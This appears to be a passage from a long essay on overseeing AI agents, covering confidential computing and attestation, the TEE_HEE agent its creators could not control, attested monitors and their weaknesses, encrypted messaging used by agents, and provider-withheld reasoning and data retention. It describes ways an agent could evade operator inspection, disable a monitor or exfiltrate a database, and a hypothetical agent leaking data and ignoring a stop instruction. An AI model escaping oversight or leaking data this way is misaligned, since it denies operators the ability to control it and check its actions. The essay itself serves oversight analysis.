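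KrakenGuard checks every possible path through an eBPF program against a policy before the program enters the kernel. The policy can restrict which memory the program reads and which kernel functions it calls, and the check commonly takes less than 30 seconds. The operator could use this to limit what a monitoring vendor's software collects, but would still have to trust whoever writes the policy.

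A simpler precaution is to run the agent on a machine that nobody else uses, or at least under a separate account, so that the monitor can reach fewer private sessions. Records from AgentSight or AgentLoupe, like a proxy's log, will still contain any customer data that the agent sends to its model.

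## Confidential computing and agents their hosts cannot inspect

Kernel monitoring works because whoever administers a machine can normally read everything in its memory. Confidential computing removes that ability by having the processor encrypt a program's memory with keys that the machine's owner can't obtain. The owner can still run the program but can't read its memory.

### How the hardware keeps the owner out

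A cloud company's server usually runs virtual machines for many customers. A program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among them and can ordinarily read every customer's memory. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper last updated in October 2026, describes how AMD's server processors prevent this. A dedicated security processor generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and passes it to the part of the chip that writes to main memory. The hypervisor never has the key. It also can't move encrypted blocks unnoticed, because the encryption depends on each block's physical address and the processor records each block's owner. A hostile hypervisor's main remaining attack is to stop the virtual machine from working. Nvidia's chips extend this protection to the graphics processors that language models need.

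The result is a protected environment, which the industry calls a trusted execution environment, or TEE. On its own it would do little for an outsider, who couldn't tell it from an ordinary server whose owner merely claimed to use one. Attestation, a signed hardware statement of which software is running in the environment, supplies the evidence. When a phone connects to WhatsApp's system, it works like this:

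1. The phone sends a random number with its request.
2. Software in the environment generates a new pair of keys for the connection and asks the security processor for a report.
3. The security processor fills the report with hashes of the software that the environment loaded, the versions of its firmware, and a hash that covers the random number and the new public key. It signs the report with a key specific to that chip.
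4. The phone checks that the signature leads back to AMD, that the number and the key are the right ones, and that an outside log lists the software. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report, and the key ties the report to this particular connection.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show what it does, so somebody still has to read the code and confirm that it produces the same hash. Even that leaves much about an AI agent's behavior uncertain, because the same model can behave well or badly depending on what it reads.

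Attestation also drops RFC 3552's assumption that the endpoint is sound. Sardar (2026) points out in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* that it assumes an adversary there, perhaps with administrator rights or physical control of the device. The suspected adversary is whoever holds the machine, which may well be the agent's operator, rather than the agent.

### Hosts and software suppliers

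Confidential computing lets a hospital analyse patients' records on rented servers without showing them to the cloud company. It can also protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an arrangement in which the environment receives the key to the weights only after attestation succeeds, and decrypts them only in protected memory. One firm can then run another firm's model without being able to copy it.

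In both cases the host can't see inside, but the party that supplied the software may still see a great deal, because it decided what the software records and sends out.

Suppose the software company with the coding agent rents a confidential virtual machine and builds the contents itself. It can install a kernel monitor there and send the results to its security team. Only the cloud company loses the ability to inspect the agent. If the software company instead buys a finished agent from a vendor, sealed in a protected environment, and runs it on its own server, the software company becomes the host. It can see the traffic's destination and volume, and it can switch the machine off. It can't examine the agent's memory, and it can't add its proxy's certificate to the agent's trust store unless the vendor allows it. Without that certificate, if the agent uploaded the customer database at 3:10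 a.m., the security team could see the size and destination of the upload but not what it contained.

Confidential computing is usually optional for the customer, so an operator can keep its agent open to inspection by running it in an ordinary virtual machine. A vendor with valuable weights might refuse to run its model that way. But protecting the weights is a reason to seal off the model, not the runtime that carries out its commands, which is what the operator most needs to inspect.

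### Private inference services

Some companies now run language models in protected environments so that they can't read people's conversations with the models. Apple announced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024, and publishes every production build of the software to a public log. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, takes a similar approach. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes WhatsApp's Private Processing as following essentially the same pattern as Apple's system.

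Meta first used Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. In May 2026, Meta extended it to whole conversations with its assistant, under the name Incognito Chat (*Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*). Meta promised to process these conversations in an environment that "even Meta can't see" and to make them disappear by default.

Meta tries to hide who is asking as well as what they ask. Each request passes through another company's relay, which receives the phone's address but cannot read the content. Meta's system, which picks a server, receives the encrypted request without the address. The environment keeps nothing once the session ends, so the phone has to resend the earlier conversation with every new message.

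Web search is an exception. If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it out of the environment unencrypted, through Meta, to a search company. Meta doesn't link queries to the user, and it limits them to 100 characters each and five per prompt. Users can see the queries or turn search off.

Meta can no longer have staff read conversations to look for misuse, but it retains several other measures:

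| Measure | Where it operates | What Meta learns |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a request | Inside the environment | Nothing about the conversation |
| Separate classifiers check prompts and answers | Inside the environment | Nothing, including the result |
| A user reports a message | On the user's phone | What the user chose to report |
| Approved logs and counters | Exported from the environment | Errors, workload and similar technical data |
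| Host monitoring | On the machine around the environment | Signs of tampering, such as unexpected programs or logins |

Meta designed the system to hide the size of the traffic to and from the classifiers, because the size might reveal their results. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that the assistant would first steer people towards helpful information, then refuse, and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely" (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). Incognito Chat accepts only text, and users have to confirm their age.

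Christakis and Swire think these measures are real but incomplete. Classifiers miss ambiguous requests, new tricks for getting round a model's refusals, and harmful requests built up over many messages. With an ordinary chatbot, a human reviewer may later notice what the classifier missed and contact the police. With a confidential one, nobody can do this unless the user reports the conversation. The provider also can't study these conversations to improve its safeguards.

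Many legal claims against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew, and a company that can't read conversations knows less. Christakis and Swire expect plaintiffs to argue instead that the company should have known, and they want accountability to move to the design stage, when the company sets the rules for refusals and classifiers. That may be tolerable for a service that answers questions, but it is much less tolerable for an agent that can change files and spend money, because somebody needs to find out afterwards what happened.

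It was still not entirely clear this year whether outsiders could check Meta's promises. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reported in August that Meta was still rolling the feature out. It also cited the security firm Secorizon, which examined 40 sections of the public verification log in May and found that 30 were still at their starting point and ten had not been set up. TechRepublic noted that this didn't show Meta could read anyone's chats. Meta now gives eligible researchers access to the programs it runs, but it keeps the models and their standing instructions private and logs only their hashes.

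A service like this hides conversations from the provider, but not from the person or company using it. If the software company's agent used one, the company could still record every prompt and answer in the agent's runtime. WhatsApp similarly lets people export a report from their phone with their requests, the responses and the attestation. The company would, however, lose any warning the provider's misuse team might otherwise have given it.

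### The agent with its own passwords

In 2024, people from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots, which researches the Ethereum blockchain, set out to build TEE_HEE, an agent that its creators couldn't control. The MEV Letter, a weekly digest on the Flashbots forum, had listed their account of it by mid-November.

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an effort to prove that nobody was secretly operating an AI agent. It illustrates the problem with Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a popular account on X. A person copied the chatbot's answers and posted them by hand, so followers had to trust that he wasn't changing them. A promise to stop interfering would not have helped much, because he could not have proved that he had forgotten the account's password.

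TEE_HEE ran in a protected environment, had an Ethereum wallet, and posted to its X account every 30 minutes. Software inside the environment generated the wallet's key and new passwords for the X account and the email address behind it, and the creators never saw them. The environment then produced an attestation that included the account's name. Anyone could compare the attestation with the published code and conclude that the software, not its creators, controlled the account.

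The virtual machine had no remote login, and its administrator could not inspect or influence it except by stopping it. After seven days, the software would print the account's credentials to a log so that a person could take over. Until then the creators couldn't correct the agent, or log in to delete a post or read the account's private messages. They could "simply pull the power plug", since everything ran on one machine. Doing that early would presumably have destroyed the only copy of the passwords, leaving nobody able to use the account. X could still have suspended the account.

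TEE_HEE sent its model queries outside the protected environment through a router, OpenRouter, which its creators say they trusted to carry them out faithfully. Like any router, OpenRouter could have read the queries and altered the answers. This weakens the claim that TEE_HEE was provably autonomous and means that the agent's reasoning was not hidden from everyone.

The experiment was fairly harmless because the agent's posts and Ethereum transactions were public and it had little to do except post. But the seven-day limit was optional, which is worrying. The hardware would have kept the passwords secret for as long as the machine ran, and nothing obliges the next developer to include a release date.

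Others have continued to build agents of this kind. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) study agents that hold money and run social media accounts "free from human control", and describe how the open-source framework ElizaOS made them easier to create. They also describe Truth Terminal as managing its own account and wallet independently, which conflicts with Nous Research's description of a person posting by hand. The disagreement illustrates why Nous Research wanted attestation. Oasis Foundation's *Introducing WT3* presents an agent that trades digital assets from a protected environment. This is a company's account of its own product, but the stakes are clearly different, because a bad trade, unlike an embarrassing post, loses money immediately.

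### Proving that a monitor is running

Attestation can also help with oversight. If a monitor is part of the software that the hardware measures, an outsider can check that the monitor is present and hasn't been replaced. An operator could use this to show an auditor that its agents run only with logging on.

Meta already does something similar for WhatsApp, but its aim is to convince users that very little information gets out. Its engineers can't log in to a WhatsApp environment while it is serving users. A log message can leave only if it matches a list of approved patterns, and the list is part of the attested software, so Meta can't secretly loosen it. To diagnose faults, engineers use a small attested service that answers a fixed set of technical questions and limits how often they can ask some of them. The same method could show an auditor that an agent's record of commands and connections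 leaves the environment while customers' messages stay inside.

Operators can sometimes monitor a system without seeing its content. Meta says its scam detector runs on the user's device, and a protected environment processes the few signals needed to check the detector's performance. Meta receives only anonymous totals, protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can infer one person's data. An operator could learn from such totals that its agents were breaking rules more often, but not which agent had taken the customer database.

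An April 2026 forum proposal, *Letting Untrusted LLMs Sign Bitcoin Batches*, reverses the Nous Research design, which protects the agent from people. The agent runs outside the protected environment and asks it to make payments. The environment holds the signing key and enforces spending limits that the agent can't override. It works like a proxy that adds credentials to an agent's requests, except that the machine's owner can't take the key either.

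These are designs and related products, and nobody has yet shown in a published test that an attested monitor catches a misbehaving agent. The hashes describe what the environment loaded, so they would stay the same if the agent later used a kernel flaw to disable the monitor. Meta restarts its virtual machines regularly, which should limit how long such a change could last. If the monitor is a language model, attestation can confirm which model it is but not whether it detects misbehavior reliably.

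### How far to trust the proof

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system before launch. Eight were serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy guarantees. In some cases, the attestation would have looked valid even though an insider had changed how the software behaved. This is a problem for using attestation as evidence of monitoring, because an auditor could see a valid attestation for a monitor that no longer worked as described.

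Meta fixed 16 of the issues fully and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits attributes the issues to the implementation rather than the basic idea, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing the message-summary service. According to Christakis and Swire, NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the service kept no data, but warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta not colluding with the relay.

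The hardware also has weaknesses. AMD's protections don't cover some attacks that infer secrets indirectly, for instance from a program's use of shared memory. The Nvidia chips that Meta describes don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them, and Meta relies partly on the difficulty of tapping such fast connections. Sardar reported to the IETF in February 2025 that an attacker with a stolen attestation key could divert a connection to a compromised machine. He writes that three published attacks, TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM, have since exploited this in practice. He proposes performing attestation after the two ends have set up their connection and binding it to that connection. He knows of no attack on this method, but a formal proof is still in progress.

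An outside auditor needs a signed report to know that an AI laboratory has installed a monitor, whereas the software company already knows what it installed on its own server. The auditor is also in a weaker position because the laboratory has the machines in its own building. Trail of Bits warns that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, so the auditor would also want to know who can get into the server room.

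## End-to-end encrypted messages when one end is an agent

End-to-end encryption hides messages from the service that carries them, much as confidential computing hides a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. On Signal or WhatsApp, the sender's phone encrypts each message, the service passes on a scrambled version it can't read, and the recipient's phone decrypts it with a secret key stored on that phone.

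An agent can hold such a key too. Suppose the software company's coding agent has a Signal account so it can tell the engineers when a job is finished. If it had used the account to send the customer database to a stranger at 3:10 a.m., a decrypting proxy would not have helped the security team much. The proxy would have removed the TLS encryption and found a message that only the agent and the stranger could read.

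### Ends, tools and third parties

An agent in a conversation might be an end itself, a tool of the person at one end, or a third party that shouldn't be reading the messages. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) defines an end as the sender or a recipient of a message, and an endpoint as that user together with the devices she uses the app on. Everyone else is a third party, including the messaging service and any firm it hires to process messages.

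These definitions apply to one message at a time. If Alice asks Hal, a cloud assistant run by her messaging service, about tonight's weather, neither Hal nor the service is a third party to her question. If she then writes to Bob, the service is a third party to that message.

End-to-end encryption must prevent third parties from learning anything about a message's content, even whether it contains a particular word. A summary of the message or a monitor's verdict that it looks suspicious therefore needs the same protection as the message itself. The encryption doesn't have to hide who wrote to whom, when, or at what length.

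An assistant that summarises its user's chats can be a tool or a third party, depending on where its model runs. If the model runs on Alice's phone, it is part of her endpoint, and no one else can read Bob's messages. If it runs on an ordinary company server, the company becomes a third party to those messages, even though Alice may read them and asked for the summary. In late 2024, Apple's assistant used a model on the phone for simple requests and Apple's protected servers for harder ones, and could send some to ChatGPT with the user's permission. Knodel and colleagues couldn't tell from Apple's documentation how the software chose between the phone and the servers, or whether users would know which it used.

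A company's agent that answers customers is easier to classify. The customer is writing to the company, so the company is the end and the agent is its tool. The company may read what its agent receives, just as it may read letters addressed to its complaints department. But if the agent relies on a model run by another firm, it sends that firm the customer's words whenever it uses the model to decide what to do next. Encryption hides the message from the messaging service, but a third party the customer may never have heard of still receives it.

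The definitions fit two agents exchanging encrypted messages less neatly, because Knodel and colleagues describe an endpoint as a user with devices. If the agents are tools, the ends are their two operators, and each operator may read its own agent's copy of the conversation. If the agents are themselves the ends, the operators are third parties and should not be able to read the messages. The first reading is much more sensible. Knodel and colleagues value this encryption because it protects journalists, dissidents and families. If it also protected agents from their own operators, nobody could check what the agents had agreed to.

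An operator can read its agent's copy of a message but may not be able to use it as proof. Signal's protocol provides deniability, which means that nobody, not even the recipient, can prove who wrote a message. This helps a source whose correspondent later betrays her, but it also means that in a dispute between two companies, one company's log can't prove what the other's agent wrote. Matching logs from both companies would be more convincing.

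### What an assistant may do with messages

Knodel and colleagues judge an assistant by where its model runs, who could read the messages there, and whether anyone trains the model on them.

| Arrangement | Compatible with end-to-end encryption? |
|---|---|
| Model on the user's own device | Yes |
| Model on an ordinary server | No, because the server's owner can read the messages |
| Server that computes on encrypted messages without decrypting them | Probably, but one company's estimate was about $5,000 a word |
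| Server with a hardware-protected environment | No, though it is much better than an ordinary server |
| Any model trained on one user's messages and shared with others | No, because its answers may reveal those messages |

The fourth row covers private inference services such as WhatsApp's. Knodel and colleagues think that these services may well be worth using, but that companies shouldn't describe them as end-to-end encrypted, because their security depends on hardware as well as encryption.

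They make four recommendations:

1. Nobody should train a shared model on end-to-end encrypted messages.
2. An assistant should process messages on the user's device whenever possible. Elsewhere, no third party should be able to read them, and the service should use them only to fulfil that user's requests.
3. A service shouldn't advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation.
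4. Assistants should generally be off until the user turns them on.

The second recommendation conflicts with monitoring. If a firm runs an assistant on its own servers and keeps people's messages to check later whether the assistant misbehaved, it is using those messages for something other than the user's request. The fourth recommendation is hard to apply to a group chat, since a member who turns on an assistant exposes everyone else's messages. Knodel and colleagues say that a service has to consider group consent.

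Any recipient can already paste a message into ChatGPT, but Knodel and colleagues see two differences when the assistant is built in. Pasting is one person's deliberate act, while a built-in assistant sends messages to an AI routinely and for many people. The company encouraging them to use the assistant also promised not to read their messages.

### Signal's objection to agents

Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, thinks agents threaten encrypted messaging even if the encryption is sound. Slashdot quotes her warning in March 2025 that an agent would need "something that looks like root permission", which is an administrator's control over the whole device. She added that a powerful enough model would almost certainly run on a cloud server, so the data would leave the device.

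At Davos in January 2026, Signal's Meredith Whittaker described an agent that arranges dinner with friends. It needs access to the user's calendar, credit card and browser, and to the user's Signal account to message the friends. The agent brings all this together in its context window, the text its model can process at once. Whittaker concluded that "our encryption no longer matters" if an attacker can hijack that window (Slashdot, *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says*, 2026). By June she was calling such access "a kind of a backdoor" (The Next Web, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*), in response to a Microsoft executive's prediction that an agent would do people's Christmas shopping by listening to family group chats.

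Some evidence supports her concern. CyberInsider reports that the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels for Clawdbot, an open-source agent, exposed on the public internet. Some had no password or other check. In one case, anyone who found the panel could have linked a new device to the owner's Signal account and read the messages. These cases show how much an attacker gains when one program holds the credentials for all of its owner's accounts. But they resulted from mistakes by people running their own agents, so they aren't evidence that Apple's or Google's assistants are equally exposed.

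Whittaker's wording is too strong, since encryption still protects messages from everyone between the two phones, and an agent with no access to Signal doesn't weaken it. But a sender can't tell whether the recipient's phone has an agent that reads the screen.

In November 2026, Signal updated its phone apps to stop Apple's and Google's assistants from reading chats that way. The new block is on by default, and Klosowski (2026) welcomed it in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*. Signal's Windows app already blocked screenshots by default, mainly to keep messages out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that captures and stores what is on the screen. Signal conceded that the Windows block might interfere with the screen readers that visually impaired people use. Each block protects only one end of the conversation. The help page *Screen Security* warns that the setting can't stop the other person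 from taking a screenshot.

End-to-end encryption protects messages between the ends but not at the ends. Whittaker fears that an agent at one end will see too much. An intrusive agent on Alice's phone, for example, can read messages that the encryption was supposed to keep private. The software company fears that nobody will be able to see what an agent is doing, because a dishonest agent in its container can send encrypted messages that the security team can't read.

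A setting that keeps AI software from reading private chats can also make it harder for an operator to notice an agent leaking data. On Windows, the Signal default that blocks Recall should also block an operator's recording of an agent's screen while it uses Signal. The operator could turn the setting off on that machine without affecting anyone else's. Giving agents less access helps with both problems. A coding agent rarely needs Signal, and without an account it can neither read the engineers' chats nor use Signal to send out a database.

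Marlinspike, Signal's creator, also distinguishes between watching people and watching AI. He complains that AI companies score everything their users do and send the worst of it to human reviewers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* that Marlinspike would have laboratories train narrow models to check their general models for particular kinds of bad behaviour. His proposal gives some support to monitoring agents, but it doesn't endorse logging their conversations with people.

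### The dispute over access to private messages

Governments have sought a way to read encrypted messages, usually called exceptional access, for decades. The arguments against giving it to them are also the strongest arguments against letting operators read an agent's encrypted messages. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials recover the key with legal authority. The plan failed, but similar demands returned once phones and messaging apps began encrypting by default.

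Neumann (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, a column written with fourteen other computer scientists, gives three general reasons against it:

1. It would reverse good practice, particularly the prompt deletion of keys that forward secrecy depends on.
2. It would make systems more complex, and every new feature can interact with others to create flaws.
3. Whoever held the access keys would become a target. Chinese agents had already broken into Google's database of surveillance targets.

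They also ask which governments would get access. A British company's app might have users in China, and China could demand the same access as Britain.

Client-side scanning seems to avoid these problems. The phone checks content before encrypting it or after decrypting it, so the encryption itself doesn't change. In August 2021, Apple proposed to compare photos bound for its iCloud storage with a list of known child abuse images. Apple would have looked into an account only after a minimum number of matches, initially 30. It later abandoned the plan.

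In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), several of whom had also worked on the 2015 column, object that the limits on such a system are mostly matters of policy. Only a policy decision would keep the list to abuse images, and a software update could extend the scan from photos to text. They write, "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." They also contrast scanning with antivirus software, which searches the device to protect its user.

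Later events lend some weight to the prediction. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI admitted that the attacker had discussed the attack with ChatGPT and that the company had chosen not to alert the authorities. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) reports that many Canadians asked why. The question is reasonable, and it arose because OpenAI had a record of the conversations. An operator that keeps its agents' conversations for security should expect similar demands.

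In *Security Is Not Enough*, Monteiro (2026) argues that the case against exceptional access can't rest on security alone. Opponents have made progress by showing that access for the police also creates openings for criminals. But cryptographers are now trying to design secure access, and if they succeeded, that argument would no longer hold. The security argument also doesn't explain the reaction to Apple's scanner. Monteiro points out that Abelson and colleagues never claimed the scanner was less secure than scanning photos on a server, as other companies already did. Their deepest objection was to searching everyone's devices constantly and without suspicion.

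Monteiro thinks it may be intrusive for a phone to run a system that treats its user as an adversary. He doesn't fully explain what privacy protects beyond security, so that question remains open. The law is also unsettled. By early 2026, the EU's draft law no longer made scanning compulsory, though critics feared that other provisions could bring it back. In Britain, Apple had withdrawn end-to-end encryption for iCloud data after a government order and was still unable to offer it.

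### Reading the agent's own copy

An operator can argue that it needs no exceptional access, because its agent's software decrypts each incoming message and the operator can then copy the text from the runtime's log or the machine's memory. This requires no key from the messaging service and no change to the other party's phone. Only a vendor that had sealed the agent in a protected environment could prevent it.

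This answers the first two of Neumann's objections fairly well, because the messaging app still deletes its keys and its developers don't have to add anything. The third objection still partly applies. Forward secrecy prevents a thief who steals the agent's current keys from reading last month's messages, but the thief could still read them by stealing the operator's log. Keeping the log for a long time therefore removes much of the benefit of forward secrecy for both the operator and the other party. Deleting old entries sooner would reduce the harm, but it would also remove evidence of problems that are discovered late.

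The reply answers the fear of repurposing better when the monitor runs on a server used only by agents than when it runs on an engineer's laptop. The server isn't anyone's personal device, so extending the monitor to people would mean installing it somewhere new. On the laptop, changing a setting might be enough to make the agent's monitor search the engineer's data, and Abelson and colleagues distrust limits of that kind.

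The reply also answers Monteiro's point about adversaries, at least on the operator's side. The company is treating its own agent, on its own machine, as a possible adversary, and it doesn't suspect any person there.

The person at the other end may still have expected privacy. Suppose the engineers add the coding agent to their Signal group so they can ask it about failed builds. Later, one of them tells the group that she is ill or looking for another job. The agent receives the message too, and her employer, which operates the agent, reads the agent's copy. The company hasn't broken the encryption, but the result for her is much the same as if it had put a scanner on her phone.

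Under the definitions of Knodel and colleagues, the company can argue that it was an intended recipient, because the engineers added its agent themselves. That argument is weak if the engineers thought they were adding a tool rather than their employer. The difference between pasting a message and building in an assistant applies here too. A colleague who repeats the news breaks a confidence once, but an operator that logs every group its agents belong to collects such news routinely.

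A customer who writes to a company's agent has less reason to be surprised that the company can read her message, since she meant it to. But she may not expect the security team to keep the message for a year. If her assistant writes on her behalf, the exchange looks like one between two agents, but it still contains a person's details.

The phone assistant is the hardest case because the operator's identity is in dispute. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, a January 2025 post on Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green asks whom such an agent works for. He imagines police asking a suspect's assistant whether its user might be cheating on his taxes. Officials might even call this method privacy-preserving, because no officer would have to look through the suspect's papers. The assistant could answer regardless of whether the model ran on the phone or on protected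 hardware, so the user's privacy would depend on who had permission to question it.

Green's question is easy to answer for the coding agent, which works for the software company. A phone assistant acts for its user, but its maker controls the software and may be held responsible for the assistant's mistakes. If that makes the maker the operator, "its own agent's copy" includes every private chat on the phone. The reply doesn't justify giving the maker that access, because it holds only when the operator is also the intended recipient of the messages.

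Whatever the law requires, an operator can tell people before they write that it reads what the agent receives, and it can keep the agent out of groups where people talk among themselves. It could also store the full text of messages the agent sends but only hashes of those it receives. The security team could then detect the agent sending out a database without the operator storing most of what other people wrote. But if an incoming message contained a prompt injection, the team could see what the agent sent as a result but not the text that caused it.

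## Reasoning and records that the model provider withholds

An operator can log everything its agent receives and still be unable to read part of it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes checking the session logs that Claude Code had saved on his machine. He expected to find the model's reasoning but found a 600-character signature and no text in its place. A decrypting proxy would have recorded much the same thing, because the provider encrypts the reasoning before sending the response.

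Reasoning here means the text a model writes before it answers, in which it restates the problem, tries approaches and checks intermediate results. This text comes closer than any other record to explaining why an agent acted. The software company's proxy might show that the agent uploaded the customer database at 3:10 a.m., and a kernel monitor might show which program opened the file. The reasoning might show whether the agent was following a malicious instruction from a web page or had mistaken the database for test data.

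### Summaries, empty fields and encrypted blocks

Providers now return less of a model's reasoning than they used to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, no display setting returns the full text. Newer Claude models return an empty field by default, and a developer who asks for readable text gets a summary written by a different model. Some blocks have no readable text because Anthropic has redacted them for safety.

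OpenAI doesn't return raw reasoning either. Developers can ask for a summary, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes similar encrypted blocks for Gemini 3.

An operator that wants summaries has to ask for them in advance. The setting applies to each request as the agent makes it, so a security team can't turn it on later to get summaries of past requests.

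Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, saying what they have found and what they will do next. Anthropic describes these updates as written for the person watching the agent, not as reasoning. They help an operator follow a long task, but the operator should treat them like any other report the agent makes about itself.

The operator can also see how much reasoning there was, because both companies charge for its full length. Like the size of an encrypted upload, the length is only a hint. Ten thousand words of reasoning before a routine upload would be odd, but the operator couldn't tell from the length what the model was considering.

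### How the conversation continues

When the runtime sends the conversation back to the model, it has to include the reasoning, or the model will lose track of why it ran a command. The encrypted block makes this possible without showing the reasoning to the operator:

1. The model reasons and then asks the runtime to run a command.
2. The provider encrypts the reasoning with a key it doesn't share, and sends the encrypted block along with the request.
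3. The runtime runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back, with the block unchanged.
4. The provider checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and gives the reasoning back to the model.

Google Cloud calls the block a "save state". If the runtime leaves out a required block, Gemini 3 models return an error.

The provider is in effect both the sender and the recipient of the encrypted reasoning, and the operator's runtime only carries it. Controlling the network and the server therefore doesn't help the operator much. A proxy can remove the TLS encryption but not the provider's own layer of encryption beneath it, and searching the server's memory won't reveal the key because the server never holds it.

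On the newest models, the provider also checks the conversation that came before the block. If someone has edited an earlier message, Anthropic may reject the request, and OpenAI drops the reasoning. If an operator's proxy removes passwords from requests to the model, it has to make exactly the same changes every time it forwards the conversation. Otherwise the agent may stop working or lose its earlier reasoning.

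### Why providers hide reasoning

Providers' main commercial reason for withholding reasoning is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the output of a better one. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, explain that reasoning is especially valuable for this because it is much more detailed than the answer. OpenAI removes a block of reasoning if a customer tries to reuse it in another organisation or with a less capable model, and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation".

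Providers also withhold reasoning for safety. A model may work through dangerous information before refusing to provide it, and its reasoning could also reveal how its refusals work. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. On several models, Anthropic may also refuse requests for the model to reproduce its reasoning in the answer, so an operator can't reliably get around the restriction by asking for it there.

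The default also lets the answer start to appear sooner, because Anthropic doesn't have to send a summary first.

These are reasonable grounds for not showing full reasoning to everyone with an account, but they are weaker when a company is investigating its own agent. Its security team needs the reasoning from one night, which is far less than a competitor would need to train a model.

Panfilov and colleagues found that outsiders could recover encrypted reasoning from session logs that developers had shared publicly, and that some of it contained personal information and passwords. Operators should therefore protect logs that contain encrypted blocks as carefully as readable logs, even though they can't check what the blocks contain.

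### How far to rely on the text

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. That is probably enough for a developer who wants to know why a test failed, but an investigator may care about a minor detail, such as a passing doubt about whether the agent had permission to open a file. If the summary mentions no such doubt, the operator can't tell whether the reasoning contained one, because the operator can't see the original.

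The same limit affects tools such as AgentSight, which compare an agent's actions to its exchanges with the model. They can read the model's answers and commands, but at best only a summary of its reasoning.

Even the full text of the reasoning would not settle why the agent acted. The model under suspicion wrote it, and the provider's check on the reasoning block shows only that the text came from the model, not that it is honest or complete. The reasoning does have an advantage over a report written afterwards, because the model uses it to do the work. An agent planning a complicated theft would probably have to work out some of the steps there. A simple action may leave no reasoning at all, because many Claude models decide whether a request needs any.

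Reasoning that reveals a harmful plan is therefore stronger evidence than reasoning that appears harmless. A plan to send the customer database to a stranger would give the company good grounds to stop the agent immediately, but if the upload were described as a backup, the company should still check the destination in the proxy's log. A company that can't read the reasoning can usually still establish what happened, but it will find it harder to decide whether to rewrite the agent's instructions, block a malicious web page or stop using the model.

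### What zero retention takes away

Providers may also keep their own records. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. Under a zero-retention agreement, which OpenAI has to approve, it doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. This protects a hospital's patients or a law firm's clients, because nobody can later steal or read their information from OpenAI's logs.

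It also removes a record that the agent could not have altered. If the agent had deleted its own log at 3:15 a.m., the provider's copy might have shown what the agent had been doing. The software company can make up for most of this loss by logging its model requests at a proxy.

A proxy's log doesn't make up for the missing reasoning, though. When OpenAI stores nothing, it returns the reasoning as an encrypted block for the customer to keep. Reading it later requires both the customer's copy, which is the only lasting one, and a key that only OpenAI has. If the runtime discards the block at the end of the session, nobody can read the reasoning afterward.

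Zero retention makes some misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then discarding it isn't enough. Some of the cases Anthropic had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar argument and gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.

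### Exceptions to zero retention

Both companies now make exceptions to zero retention. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, whatever the customer's agreement. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models after giving written notice. Under one alternative, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it, but only to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under another, Private Retention, it keeps content in encrypted logs that its staff don't review unless the law requires it.

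Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Its *Covered Models* lists these and their successors as models whose prompts and responses it keeps for at least 30 days by default, even when customers use them through another company's cloud. Customers who already had zero retention could keep it for other Claude models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) contrasted Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's.

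The contrast has since become smaller. In September, Anthropic began offering eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models while it prepared a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Bonifacic reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers (*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026). The service was in public beta (Pogorelec, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026).

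### Monitoring on the customer's behalf

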